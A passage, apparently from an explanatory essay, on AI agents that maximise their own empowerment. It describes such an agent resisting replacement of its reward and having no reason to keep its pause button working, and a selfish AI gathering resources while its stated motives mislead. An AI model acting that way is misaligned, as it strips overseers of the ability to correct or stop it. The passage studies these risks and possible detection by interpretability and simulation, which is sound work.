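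An artificial agent that maximises its own empowerment may also avoid commitment, hoarding resources or hovering above the landing site. It has less reason than a person to stop, because it has no other use for its options. This matters most if its designers want it to wait in a good position and then carry out a task. They need a way to replace the reward when they assign the task, and the agent may resist the replacement if the task would leave it with fewer options.

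Heitzig and Potham's robot has a reason to keep its pause button working, because being able to press the button is part of the person's power. An agent that counts only its own options lacks that reason, because the button can only take options away from it. Adding people's power to the agent's reward could restore the reason, but it would bring the same difficulties with weights and models of behaviour.

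It may also be hard to tell from the outside which of the two rewards an AI has. Cannell expects an AI that wants to empower people to begin by increasing its own knowledge and resources, which it needs in order to help. A selfish AI would begin the same way, and what either one says about its motives would be weak evidence. He suggests looking for the difference with interpretability tools, which examine an AI's internal workings, and in closed simulations, where the behaviour of the two kinds of AI would diverge sooner.
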